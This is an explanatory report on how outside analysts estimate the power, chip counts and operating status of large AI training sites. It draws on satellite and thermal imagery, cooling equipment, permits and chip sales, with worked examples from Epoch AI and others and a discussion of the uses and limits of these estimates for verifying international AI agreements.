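# Physical Signs of Large AI Training Clusters as Public Indicators

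## What is a frontier training cluster, and why can outsiders see it?

A frontier training cluster is a set of AI chips networked to train one model together, at the scale that the most capable AI models of the day require. The largest clusters sit in purpose-built sites that can draw more than a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a city the size of San Diego, and cost tens of billions of dollars each. Buildings of this size show up in satellite images, and their owners usually have to file papers with utilities and permit offices. A *physical indicator* is a fact about a computing site, its power supply or its chips that outsiders can observe and use to estimate computing capacity.

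Much of the public work on such estimates comes from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute that keeps open databases of AI sites and chip sales. Governments also have reason to want these estimates. If two rival states agreed to limit AI training, each would want to know what the other was building without relying on its word.

### Chips, training runs and clusters

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to draw images on a screen. Nvidia is the best-known maker. Google, Amazon and Huawei design their own AI chips, called TPU, Trainium and Ascend respectively.

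A training run turns an untrained model into a working one. The chips work through an enormous body of text and other data, measure how badly the model predicts it, and repeatedly make small changes to the model's huge number of adjustable values. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier run at about 10^26 calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of took about 5 × 10^26 calculations and produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI finds that the number of calculations used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

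A single chip is too slow to train a frontier model. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform at most about 1.98 × 10^15 calculations a second on the 8-bit numbers common in training. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would take one H100 about 8,000 years. It would take 100,000 of them 29 days, and longer in practice, because no real run keeps its chips at their peak.

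Chips that share the work of training must combine their results after each small step before they can begin the next, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. Operators therefore pack the chips close together and connect them with very fast links. This crowding makes the sites so hot and conspicuous.

An *AI data center* is one or more nearby buildings that run chips made for AI and have a common chip owner or operator. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the buildings are less than 10 km apart, and it does not require that a network join them. A training cluster may fill part of a data center, all of it, or several data centers linked by fiber-optic cable. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, serves the AI company Anthropic. In The New York Times' *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown describes the attraction of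 a single location: "If you want to do one big run, you can do it."

Operators divide sites among many jobs, including answering users' requests. Ostrovsky reports that, for three developers with available figures, the final training run took less than a quarter of the computing they used for research and development. A site's capacity limits the size of any training run confined to it, but is not direct evidence that such a run took place.

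### From electricity to heat

A training cluster's servers sit in racks, which are metal cabinets. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes Nvidia's standard rack, which holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall, takes up about half a square meter of floor, and draws more than 100 kilowatts. Racks in non-AI data centers commonly draw about 10 kilowatts. Nearly all of the Nvidia rack's electricity turns into heat inside the cabinet, about as much as forty electric kettles boiling continuously.

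Blown air cannot carry that much heat away from so small a space. In most modern AI data centers, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the chips, leaves the rack, and passes its heat to a separate stream of water, which pumps send out of the computer halls. The heat then has to go into the open air. One common method is the cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. Another is the air-cooled chiller, a large refrigeration unit whose fans blow outside air across hot coils. Both must stand outdoors or on the roof, and a big site needs long rows of them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support about 200 megawatts, in a September 2025 image of xAI's second large site in Memphis, Tennessee, which was then under construction. At that ratio, a gigawatt would take about 600 chillers.

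A frontier training cluster needs a substation, a fenced yard of transformers that lowers high-voltage electricity to a usable voltage. It also needs backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in rows beside the buildings. The plans for one of the data centers that Amazon is building for Anthropic list 238 of them. Where the grid cannot deliver power soon enough, companies install gas turbines and use *behind-the-meter power*, which is generated and used on site without passing through the public grid. xAI placed turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi. Analysts working partly from aerial photographs have counted 89 turbines and 1,377 large Tesla battery units for the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*.

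All this takes land, labor and time. The site that OpenAI uses at Abilene, Texas, part of its Stargate building program, covers 875 acres, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, and was due to take around two years to build. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) dates the first land clearing at New Carlisle to February 2024 and the first seven working buildings to June 2025, so an observer with satellite images had about sixteen months' notice. The interval can be much shorter. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus site in 122 days, partly because it began with an existing building.

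New Carlisle, one of the largest AI sites in the world, is also an exception to the general rule about heat. Amazon cools many of its data centers directly with outside air, and this one has no external cooling plant, the sign analysts rely on most. Epoch AI instead followed its progress through roofs, generators, an air quality permit and a public remark by the head of Amazon's cloud business. Epoch AI's *Methodology* predicts that cooling directly with outside air will become less viable as chips grow hotter.

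Epoch AI concludes from the size of the cooling equipment that a secret AI version of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, would be much harder to hide than the original. This is persuasive for ordinary commercial construction, but the evidence comes from companies that had little reason to disguise their sites and often advertised them. A state trying to hide a cluster would have options that these companies never needed.

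### Units of measurement

Reports about AI data centers mix several measures of size that differ widely. For example, the company behind Colossus 2 disclosed the size of its first group of chips there in an S-1 filing, which a firm submits to American regulators before selling shares to the public. The filing lists about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the servers.

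An *H100-equivalent* (H100e) expresses computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit performance. Each GB200 processor in the example can perform about 5.0 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, against 1.98 quadrillion for an H100:

110,000 × 5.0 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 278,000 H100e

*IT power* is the electrical power that the computing equipment can draw, without cooling and other building loads. It exceeds server power because the switches and management machines between the servers also use electricity. Epoch AI allows 14 percent for them:

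210 MW × 1.14 ≈ 239 MW of IT power

*Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean a building that spends nothing on cooling, lighting or electrical losses. Engineers normally average it over a year. For sizing a site the relevant figure is the peak PUE, the ratio of the two capacities, which tends to be a little higher because cooling works hardest on hot days. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked at the end of November 2026 had 20.4 gigawatts of total capacity and 15.7 of IT power:

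20.4 ÷ 15.7 ≈ 1.3

*Facility power* is the total power a site can draw, or IT power multiplied by peak PUE. Where it has no better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else:

239 MW × 1.4 ≈ 335 MW of facility power

The same cluster can therefore be described as 210, 239 or 335 megawatts, depending on the source. Epoch AI estimates that the GPUs account for only about 41 percent of the 335 megawatts. All three figures describe capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of that.

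### The largest sites at present

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked the five largest known AI data centers as follows. The last column applies Epoch's cost model of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100e) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | $47 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | $39 billion |
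| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | $31 billion |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | $26 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | $24 billion |

Such rankings change quickly. Only weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI also expects only about four in five of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the newer Colossus 2 estimate, that is a range of roughly 890 to 1,740 megawatts, which is enough to make the order of the top two uncertain.

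Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power requires knowing which chips it uses. Abilene has less power than New Carlisle but more computing capacity, because its newer Nvidia chips do more work per watt than Amazon's Trainium2. The difference in efficiency is wider at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei runs its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put that site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100e in November 2026, or 14 percent of Colossus 2's power and 5 to 6 percent of its computing capacity.

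In August 2024 the largest single site had about 80,000 H100e of computing capacity, and Epoch AI finds that this record has since doubled every seven months. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because chips have become more efficient.

The $38 billion per gigawatt consists of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Epoch AI applies the same rate to every site, regardless of its chips or location, so the costs in the table are the power estimates multiplied by this rate.

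### What outsiders look at, and what for

Outsiders use four kinds of indicator. Satellite and aerial images show cleared land, roofs, cooling plant, generators and substations, and images taken over time show when each stage of work happened. Power and building records, such as air quality permits and the *interconnection request* (an application to a utility or grid operator to connect a new large load or power plant), show planned capacity before there is anything to photograph. Chip sales data, which analysts assemble from financial reports and market estimates, give a world total but not the chips' locations. That total was over 15 million H100e in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Company statements sometimes include a chip count. For example, Amazon's cloud chief said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2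 chips were running in Indiana.

An agreement between states could use this information as a *trigger*, an agreed observation that brings an obligation into force. Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs from the day any single site passed two gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will pass that threshold by the second quarter of 2028, when it is due for completion at about 2,263 megawatts. Epoch AI had earlier expected, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), that the site would be fully operational by September 2027.

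A *compliance check* is an observation used to judge whether a party is meeting an existing obligation. If the two states had agreed to stop building new sites, each could photograph the other's construction sites to look for activity. Commercial images are good enough for this at a known location. Epoch AI used them to find that work on the second phase of the Wisconsin site stopped in January 2025.

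To use the pictures as a trigger, observers need to measure one very large site well. To use them for the compliance check, they also need to be confident that there is no *undeclared cluster*, meaning one that a party to the agreement has not reported, whether or not the building is visible. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Much of the remainder is in smaller or older sites that Epoch has not tried to catalog, so the gap does not measure how much capacity is being concealed. Still, a database with this coverage would be a poor basis for telling a government that nothing was missing.

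## How do analysts get from a satellite image to a number of chips?

Satellites can't see chips through a roof, so analysts estimate their number indirectly. They find the site, date its construction, count the machines that release heat outdoors, estimate electrical power from that count, and then estimate the number of chips from the power. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that outsiders often have little direct information about a site's power, which they need to estimate its computing capacity or cost. Cooling equipment is a useful clue to power because all the heat a site produces has to go outdoors.

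### Finding a site

Most searches begin with text. Epoch AI takes its leads from company announcements, news reports, social media posts, commercial databases and its own earlier list of GPU clusters. Some leads name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through satellite images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings on it matched Amazon's in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about. When they can't find a site in images, they use AI tools to search documents for its street address.

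Warehouses and factories can be as big as data centers, so a large roof alone is weak evidence of a data center. Epoch AI's researchers look for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. From above, cooling units are boxes with fans on top, and backup generators are plainer boxes, sometimes with exhaust stacks. According to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse.

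Substations vary most from country to country. In the United States they are usually open gray lots full of metal frames. In China they often sit inside a rectangular building with cables coming out of it, and in the United Arab Emirates operators may put them indoors because of the heat. The Federation of American Scientists drew most of its patterns from American sites and calls them guidelines, so an analyst should expect more mistakes outside the United States. A substation next to a data hall may also serve another customer.

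It is less certain whether analysts could find a large site without a lead. The Federation doubts that this is always feasible, even for sites of 50 to 100 megawatts and above, because the buildings can look too generic. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI agreements, says satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, citing an earlier estimate. Epoch AI's practice fits the Federation's view better, since it relies heavily on news and announcements to know where to look.

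### What the images show and what they cost

The resolution of an image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites take 10-meter images that anyone can download for free, with a new one roughly every three days unless clouds block the view. At that resolution an analyst can see land clearing, new roads and the outlines and roofs of large buildings, but no equipment. The change from field to building site is clear enough to measure automatically. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* used the same images to compute a vegetation index, which compares the red light plants absorb with the near-infrared light they reflect.

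In images with 50-centimeter resolution, analysts can recognize the main parts of a site, including data halls, substations, rows of generators and cooling towers. A cooling tower fan 5.5 meters across spans 11 pixels. The fans on an air-cooled chiller are much smaller, and a one-meter fan would span only two. Analysts need images at 30 centimeters or finer to count those.

Companies such as Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor sell images for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, depending on the place, the resolution and the seller. At those rates, one picture of the Abilene campus, which covers about 3.5 square kilometers, would cost between about $50 and more than $1,000. The Federation of American Scientists says that recent high-resolution images cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each and that this is often prohibitive. That may be true for a residents' group,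 but the cost is negligible for a government watching a site worth $31 billion.

High-resolution images are also available only at irregular intervals. Sellers hold large archives but may have nothing recent of a given place, and then the buyer must pay for a satellite to take a new picture. Epoch AI uses both archived and newly ordered images, and its public record of Abilene shows five high-resolution images for more than two years of construction. Epoch AI fills the gaps with the free images, and sometimes with drone video and thermal images, which help show whether a site is running.

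### Dating the construction

Data centers are built in a fairly fixed order. The Federation lists site clearing, planning of the data halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, outer cladding, installation of cooling and electrical equipment, and finally commissioning, when engineers test everything before use. Commissioning happens indoors, so analysts have to infer the opening date. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, to allow time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI doesn't count the building as operating until there is evidence of both.

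Smaller signs help analysts judge whether a building is running. In *The Unseen Progress*, SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, concluded that two buildings at Google's campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, probably did not have full power. The buildings looked complete, but their parking lots were unfinished and not yet full. In Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, analysts judged a building operational because colored smears in the image indicated that its cooling fans were turning.

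Abilene is the best documented case. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* begins with land clearing on May 31, 2024, and dates the opening of the first building to around September 26, 2025. An image from that day shows neatly parked cars beside the building, while trucks and construction equipment still surround the one next door. Four days later, Crusoe, the site's developer, announced that the first phase was live. OpenAI had said that Oracle began delivering racks in June, and Epoch AI's analysts thought three months was enough time to install about 50,000 GPUs.

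The next two buildings were harder to date. They looked complete in March 2026, but fewer cars stood outside them than outside the first pair. On April 22 Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operational, which matched the first two buildings alone. Epoch AI allowed another month and estimated that the next two came online on May 23. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data center projects, reported in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that they were still not online in June. By September 10 Oracle had delivered six buildings to its customer. If everyone meant the same thing by "online", Epoch AI's date was about one to sixteen weeks early.

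Oracle had given no opening date for the last two Abilene buildings, so Epoch AI estimated one by comparison with an earlier building. In March 2026 the eighth building looked roughly as the third had looked in September 2025. The third opened about seven months after that September, so Epoch AI expected the eighth to open seven months after March and dated both remaining buildings to November 1. About 206 of the 824 megawatts that Epoch AI credits to Abilene therefore depend on this comparison.

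Build times differ widely:

| Measure | Time |
|---|---|
| First building at Abilene, from land clearing to operation | 16 months |
| First building at Google's Omaha site, from land clearing to operation | 28 months |
| Most data centers, from concept to commissioning (Federation of American Scientists) | 18 to 30 months |

The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in Epoch AI's database. Part of the range comes from differences in what counts as completion, because a campus can open its first building years before its last. Among 138 projects that SynMax followed week by week, the fastest, one of Meta's, went from land clearing to first structures in eight weeks. Free satellite images taken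 every three days would show such a site about eighteen times in that period, minus any images blocked by cloud.

Analysts can also use images to check whether a builder is exaggerating. In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers, a company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a site in Ajman with 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each, to open by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements with satellite images. Khazna said on October 15 that it had broken ground, and a free 10-meter-resolution image from the day before supports this. It shows the outline of the site and a dark line across the disturbed earth, which a sharper image a month later showed to be the start of a road.

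On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end. Images from late May and June still show foundation work, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. The Federation says Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In the same April release, Khazna said it would complete the first phase in December 2026, more than a year after the original target. Workers were still building the roof in November 2025. Even if they had finished it that month, Epoch AI's 150-day rule would put the opening in April 2026 at the earliest.

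Steel and roofs are easy to check in satellite images. If Khazna had instead claimed that it had filled a finished hall with chips, analysts could not have used the same images to disprove it.

### From fans to megawatts

Once the equipment is in place, analysts count it. Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. For an air-cooled chiller the model predicts heat removal from the number of fans. Cooling towers need a separate model, and the size of the fans matters. The formula is:

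IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling plant also removes. Total cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and facility power.

Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, gives a worked example. A close-up of one building shows 7 cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model turns this into 210.5 megawatts of cooling, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit document gives the capacity of the towers in another unit, 144,480 gallons of water a minute. Engineers count 3 gallons a minute as one cooling tower ton, which is 15,000 British thermal units an hour or 4,396 watts:

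144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but both are rated capacities. The conversion assumes that the towers cool the water by a standard amount, and nobody measured the heat that left the site.

The match also tests only the first step. With 210.5 megawatts of cooling and a peak PUE of 1.2, the formula gives the building an IT power between about 175 and 210 megawatts. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building there at just 79 megawatts. Spare towers, or towers sized for hotter future chips, might account for some of the difference. The permit confirms how much cooling plant Google planned but doesn't show how much computing it installed.

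Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI's analysts first studied Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they took the units outside a building for cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which don't use evaporation and remove much less heat for their size. Each cooling tower at Omaha handles about 30 megawatts, while each chiller at Colossus 2 supports less than 2 megawatts. The analysts noticed the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size, but an error half as large might have looked plausible.

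Analysts can't use cooling equipment to estimate the number of chips in Amazon's standard buildings, because none is visible. Epoch AI excludes these buildings from its cooling model, although one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. At other sites, water-cooled chillers are usually hidden indoors, but they normally need cooling towers outside.

Analysts can also estimate power capacity from floor area, which is hard to conceal because the roof is visible from above. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) covers the very large data centers that serve the biggest technology companies, and used aerial and satellite images to check each candidate site. It found that power capacity was highly correlated with floor area, and estimated unknown capacities using a machine learning model with floor area and climate among its inputs.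 This method could help with a building that has no visible cooling equipment. But because AI racks draw far more power than ordinary ones, a model trained mostly on older data centers would probably underestimate an AI hall's power capacity.

### How far to trust the power estimate

Epoch AI has checked its cooling model against outside figures wherever it could find them. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity, and the model's estimates were very close. In the other cases it had only a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that value.

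This is a good result, but the errors were larger before Epoch AI's researchers tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. A model adjusted to fit a set of cases will usually do better on those cases than on new ones. Some of the reference values are also estimates. A fair test would need sites not used in the tuning, with power figures from someone other than the modelers.

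Cooling capacity is more uncertain than the test results suggest. Specifications show that a cooling unit may remove as little as half or up to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. An image shows the number of fans but not their intended speed. Epoch AI's margin, a factor of 1.4 for 80 percent of its estimates, falls between the test results and this wider range.

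According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's estimates for the first Colossus site in Memphis ran from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published capacity of 300. The Federation's analyst got closer by comparing substations. The local utility had published a satellite image with two substations labeled, one of them as 150 megawatts. A third looked about the same size, so the analyst inferred another 150. The utility had already announced that xAI wanted an additional 150 megawatts and that a new substation would supply it, so the example only illustrates the method after the fact. The comparison was possible only because the utility had labeled a similar substation nearby.

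Analysts make better estimates when they combine several kinds of evidence. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources on the power of each building, including direct reports of capacity and estimates from its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power. Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent figure, well below the midpoint of about 165. Across eight buildings, the full range is 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts, so the choice of source can change the total by up to 400 megawatts.

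In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the six buildings delivered so far represented 618 megawatts, or 103 megawatts each. This exactly matches the IT power that Epoch AI had assigned to them, but Epoch AI already knew that Crusoe had reported 103 megawatts per building. The match shows that Oracle and Crusoe, which were working on the same project, gave consistent numbers. It is little evidence of how accurate the cooling model would have been alone.

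### From megawatts to chips

If analysts know which chips a site uses, the remaining arithmetic is simple. A server contains other parts besides its AI chips, such as ordinary processors and memory, and the *server overhead* is the ratio of the whole server's power to that of its AI chips. The IT overhead of 1.14 covers equipment outside the servers. Epoch AI's formula is:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

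For Nvidia's GB200 design the two overheads multiply to about 1.74. Epoch AI also uses 1.74 for chips from other makers, where it lacks the detail to do better. Take a site with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips rated at 1,200 watts:

100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 47,900 chips

If each chip performs 5.0 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, the site has the equivalent of about 121,000 H100s. If the power estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site could have 34,000 to 67,000 chips.

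At Abilene, the formula gives about 49,300 chips for 103 megawatts, close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI believes went into the first building. When analysts know the number of chips, they reverse the calculation to get IT power. Epoch AI considers this more reliable than counting fans, but companies seldom disclose their chip counts.

Even a disclosed number of chips can be misread. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, but people in the industry often say "GB200" when they mean one GPU. Taking the term literally in those cases doubles the estimated number of GPUs. Nvidia's data sheets can similarly lead analysts to double their estimate of computing power, because the quoted speeds normally assume that the chip can skip half the operations, as it can when many of the numbers are zero. Most training runs cannot skip them, so Epoch AI halves the quoted speeds.

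The type of chip is usually undisclosed, so analysts infer it from who owns the building and when it was ready. Epoch AI estimates which companies own which chips and assumes that a chip goes into use about three months after its sale. This implies a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs for a Google building that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft building ready by the second quarter of 2025.

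Using data on chip ownership to estimate the number of chips at a site can be circular. Epoch AI's figures for the chips xAI owns come from its study of xAI's data centers, so it cannot use them to estimate the chips in those data centers. Epoch AI says it relies only on the parts of the ownership data that are independent of its site estimates.

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on their type. Every building at Omaha has the same estimated IT power, 79 megawatts. The last column shows how much Epoch AI's running total for the site increases as each building opens.

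| Omaha building | Opening | IT power (MW) | Capacity added (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026, estimated | 79 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028, projected | 79 | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028, projected | 79 | 401,000 |

Epoch AI expects Google to fill the fifth building with much newer chips than the first, so it projects ten times as much computing there for the same power. The last two buildings account for 78 percent of the site's projected capacity, and in May 2026 the land for them was cleared but empty. Such plans can change, as when OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

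The cost estimate has a related weakness because Epoch AI applies a flat rate per gigawatt, on the grounds that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time. Each Omaha building therefore comes out at $3.0 billion, which is $75,000 per H100e in the first and about $7,500 in the fifth. The rate also ignores local wages, tax breaks and hardware discounts. The estimate is best read as the capital needed to open such a site, since an owner that borrows may not have paid the full sum when the site opens.

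### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing capacity and AI policy, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power the site uses.

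The Federation replies that satellite images still allow independent checks on construction and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity. It concedes that no ordinary satellite camera can see a GPU, but suggests that images of the foundations, taken before the roof goes on, could show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. However, it recommends using satellite images to verify construction milestones rather than to measure computing capacity, and so accepts much of what Heim and Pilz said.

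Later work has answered part of the objection. The fan-counting model gives a usable estimate of how much power a site could draw, provided that the cooling is visible and the analyst identifies it correctly. It does not give actual consumption, which Heim and Pilz said was hard to extract. Analysts can calculate the number of chips from the power once they know the chip type. The count therefore depends mostly on the type, which they get from sales data and company statements, not from the image.

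Outsiders know a good deal about what Google and Microsoft buy, but less about buyers who want to keep their purchases secret. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* infers from company disclosures and chip availability that the chips at Huawei's Horinger site are the Ascend 910B and 910C. If the same halls held the Nvidia chips used in Abilene's first building, they would have about 210,000 H100e instead of 81,000, and the cooling units outside could look the same.

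## Can outsiders tell whether a site is running, and what it is used for?

An estimate of a site's capacity doesn't establish whether the site is running or what it is used for. The building may be finished but empty, or the chips may be installed but still switched off. If the chips are running, they may only be answering users' questions, or they may be training a frontier model, the activity that an agreement on AI would most likely try to limit.

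People use "operational" for several of these conditions. Epoch AI notes that some companies date a site's opening from the day it draws power, and others from the day its first cluster comes online. Dates for the same building can differ by weeks. SynMax cites a trade database that lists the second building at Abilene as operating from July 31, 2025, eight weeks before the satellite image from which Epoch AI judged it "likely fully operational".

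Ordinary satellite images give little evidence of what happens inside a finished building. The Federation of American Scientists notes that little changes outdoors once the builders leave, and that parked cars show only that staff are probably there.

### Heat from working machines

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which every surface gives off more strongly as it warms. A working data center has to shed its heat outdoors, so its cooling units should be warmer than those of an idle one.

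On March 9, 2026, SynMax flew a thermal drone over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, owned by the cloud company Nebius. IIR Energy, a firm that tracks industrial projects, had listed the first 50-megawatt building as operating since October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that the building looked complete and had all its rooftop cooling units, but they were uniformly cold. IIR also listed the second building as operating, but the drone's pictures show a steel frame on which workers were still installing wall panels. Cold cooling units are strong evidence that a hall is not fully loaded, but weaker evidence that no racks are running, since a few working racks might warm the units only slightly.

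SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* (2026) identified a 52-megawatt building at Red Oak, Texas, as running on January 21, 2026, although IIR still listed it as under construction with a start date of February 28. Two neighboring buildings looked finished but were not operating. SynMax's middle estimate from construction images had been that the running building would open in July 2025, but the January drone flight couldn't establish when it actually did. A warm image shows only that a building had started by the date of the flight, so analysts need repeated flights to narrow down the start date. SynMax charges $1,000 per visit, which makes repeated flights affordable wherever a drone can get near the site. SynMax has an interest in the results because it sells the flights, and its reports on Vineland and Red Oak don't compare the images with metered power.

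Campaigners and journalists took the best-known thermal images of an AI company's equipment. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal group, commissioned a flight over xAI's first Memphis site. Gas Outlook, an energy news site, reports that 33 of the 35 gas turbines there were giving off heat. An ordinary photograph would have shown only that there were 35 turbines. According to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*, the photographer's use of a handheld thermal camera on an airplane gave a reporter the idea of using a drone. The reporter's drone footage from late January 2026 showed turbines running at xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* (2026) says the plant's only purpose is to power the data center behind Grok, so hot turbines there are good evidence that the data center is drawing power.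 At a site that runs on the public grid, analysts have to rely on the cooling units and perhaps the transformers.

It is harder to tell how heavily a site is being used. A cooling unit's temperature depends on the weather, the fan speed and the flow of coolant as well as on the chips, and coolant from many racks may mix before it reaches the units. At Abilene, SynMax found all the cooling modules on the second building equally warm and concluded that the computing load was balanced across the building, but the images don't support so specific a conclusion.

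Installed chips are hardest to detect when they are switched off, because a hall full of them gives off no more heat than an empty one. Warm cooling units don't prove that chips are running either, since engineers often test a new hall with electric heaters before the servers arrive. Outsiders usually find out from the companies involved that chips have been delivered.

### Thermal images from orbit

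Unlike drones, satellites don't have to fly close to a site. Until recently, however, public thermal satellites produced very coarse images. Images from NASA's Landsat program have pixels 100 meters wide, so the whole Abilene campus would fill about 350 pixels. HotSat-2, a satellite that the British company SatVu put into orbit on March 30, 2026, can take thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels, and the same campus would fill about 286,000 of them. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that commercial service began on June 29.

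At that resolution, an analyst should be able to see which buildings and rows of cooling units are warm. Individual chiller fans would be too small to make out, and even a cooling tower fan 5.5 meters across would span fewer than two pixels.

SatVu makes stronger claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), an article for investors. It says it can detect the moment a data center starts working, often days or weeks before any announcement, and can monitor sites regardless of the weather. The weather claim is too strong, because thick cloud blocks infrared. The article's example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the Rockdale image came from HotSat-1, the company's first satellite, whose camera has since failed. Like an AI data center, a bitcoin mine turns its electricity into heat, so the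 image supports the claim that the camera can see large computing sites at work. But heat alone wouldn't tell an analyst which kind of computing was going on.

HotSat-2's first published images show three energy sites and no data center. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports the satellite photographed a Cuban refinery on April 25, two days before the government announced its first refined products from domestic crude oil. This is a case of early detection, but a refinery's furnaces and flares are far hotter than a data center's cooling units.

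HotSat-2's thermal camera measures the temperature of outer surfaces, and analysts infer what is happening behind them. It doesn't see through walls, as SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* points out, so the headline of The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) is wrong if taken literally.

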